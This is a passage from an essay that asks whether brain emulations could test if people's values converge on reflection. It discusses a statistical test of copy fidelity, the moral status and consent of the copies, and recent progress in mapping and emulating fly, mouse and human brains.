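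Suppose 200 people each spend a year reflecting while 99 copies of each person do the same. Researchers then rank each person's final rating among those of that person's copies, breaking ties at random. If the copies are faithful, the original is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so about 20 of the 200 originals should fall in the lowest ten places and about 20 in the highest ten. If 60 fell in each group, the copies' conclusions would vary too little, and the variance test would understate how unsettled people's values are.

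This test only covers what the originals can do themselves. There would be no original to compare with a copy that had reflected for a million years or become far more intelligent.

### The moral status and consent of the copies

An emulation accurate enough for these experiments might be conscious and have interests. Testing 100 people with five procedures, and running each procedure 100 times per person, would require 50,000 copies. If each copy reflected for a year, the study would involve 50,000 years of life, some of it in procedures that might cause madness or addiction. Stopping a copy at the end might amount to killing it, although researchers could save its final state and perhaps restart it later.

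Consent would also be complicated. Each copy would remember agreeing to take part, but only the original would go home afterwards. A copy might reasonably want to leave, but letting copies leave would bias the results if those with certain values left more often, just as excluding people who fail comprehension checks can bias a survey. Telling the copies that they are copies could change their views on death and personal identity, but hiding it would mean deceiving them about a fundamental fact about their lives.

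Yudkowsky suggests using predictions that are too crude to be people themselves. He concedes that these might be less accurate for individuals and contain systematic errors, especially about moral questions such as which simulations are conscious. Predictions for a whole population might still be good enough, but they would not show whether any one person has settled values.

### How far brain emulation has come

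Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap set out three requirements for emulating a brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises them as scanning the brain in enough detail, turning the scan into a working model and having enough computing power to run it. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, led by Schons, finds that recordings of brain activity now capture about 100 times as much data as in 2008. But no method has yet recorded every electrical spike from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

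| Animal | Neurons | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Full wiring diagram; models reproduce some behaviours |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Full wiring diagram; simple models of the whole brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | Models of some regions, including 230,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | No emulation |

The most advanced brain emulation work is on the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues published a model of the fly's whole brain based on its wiring diagram. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it accurately predicted which other neurons a fly needs to start feeding, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. In March 2026 Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model based on this work to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. The Decoder's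 *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had not released the code linking the brain to the body.

*Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. Within days, programmers had used it to play video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault warned that nobody had uploaded a fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he explains that one of these demonstrations worked on only one track of the game and made little use of what the fly would have seen.

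Mineault also notes that a wiring diagram shows how many connections two neurons share, but not how strong each connection is, how long signals take or how individual cells respond. Shiu and his colleagues gave every neuron the same properties and estimated the strength of connections from their number. If researchers filled the gaps in human emulations with typical parameters like these, copies of different people could become more alike, and the variance test would then show convergence caused by the shared parameters.

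This shortcut works better for flies than it would for people. Flies' brains are wired very similarly to one another, and Mineault notes that this wiring accounts for most of what they do. Much of what the mammalian cortex does, by contrast, depends on learning. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) adds that Eon's simulated fly can't form memories, because nothing in the model changes its connections. An emulation with that limitation could not reflect, because it would forget each argument before it reached the next.

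Brain mapping is becoming much cheaper. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons recalls a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost over $7 billion, mostly to pay people to correct errors in the traced neurons. He now thinks it could take about five years and cost $100 million, partly because AI can do much of the correcting. The Allen Institute reports estimates of three to eight years for a full emulation of a fly or a young zebrafish, and probably a few decades for a human, whose brain has over 1,000 times as many neurons as a mouse's.

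Even with a complete human map, researchers might not be able to compare a copy with its original. They made the fly maps by staining the nervous system with heavy metals, cutting it into thin slices and photographing the slices under an electron microscope. A person mapped this way would be dead, and so could not spend a year reflecting alongside the copies.
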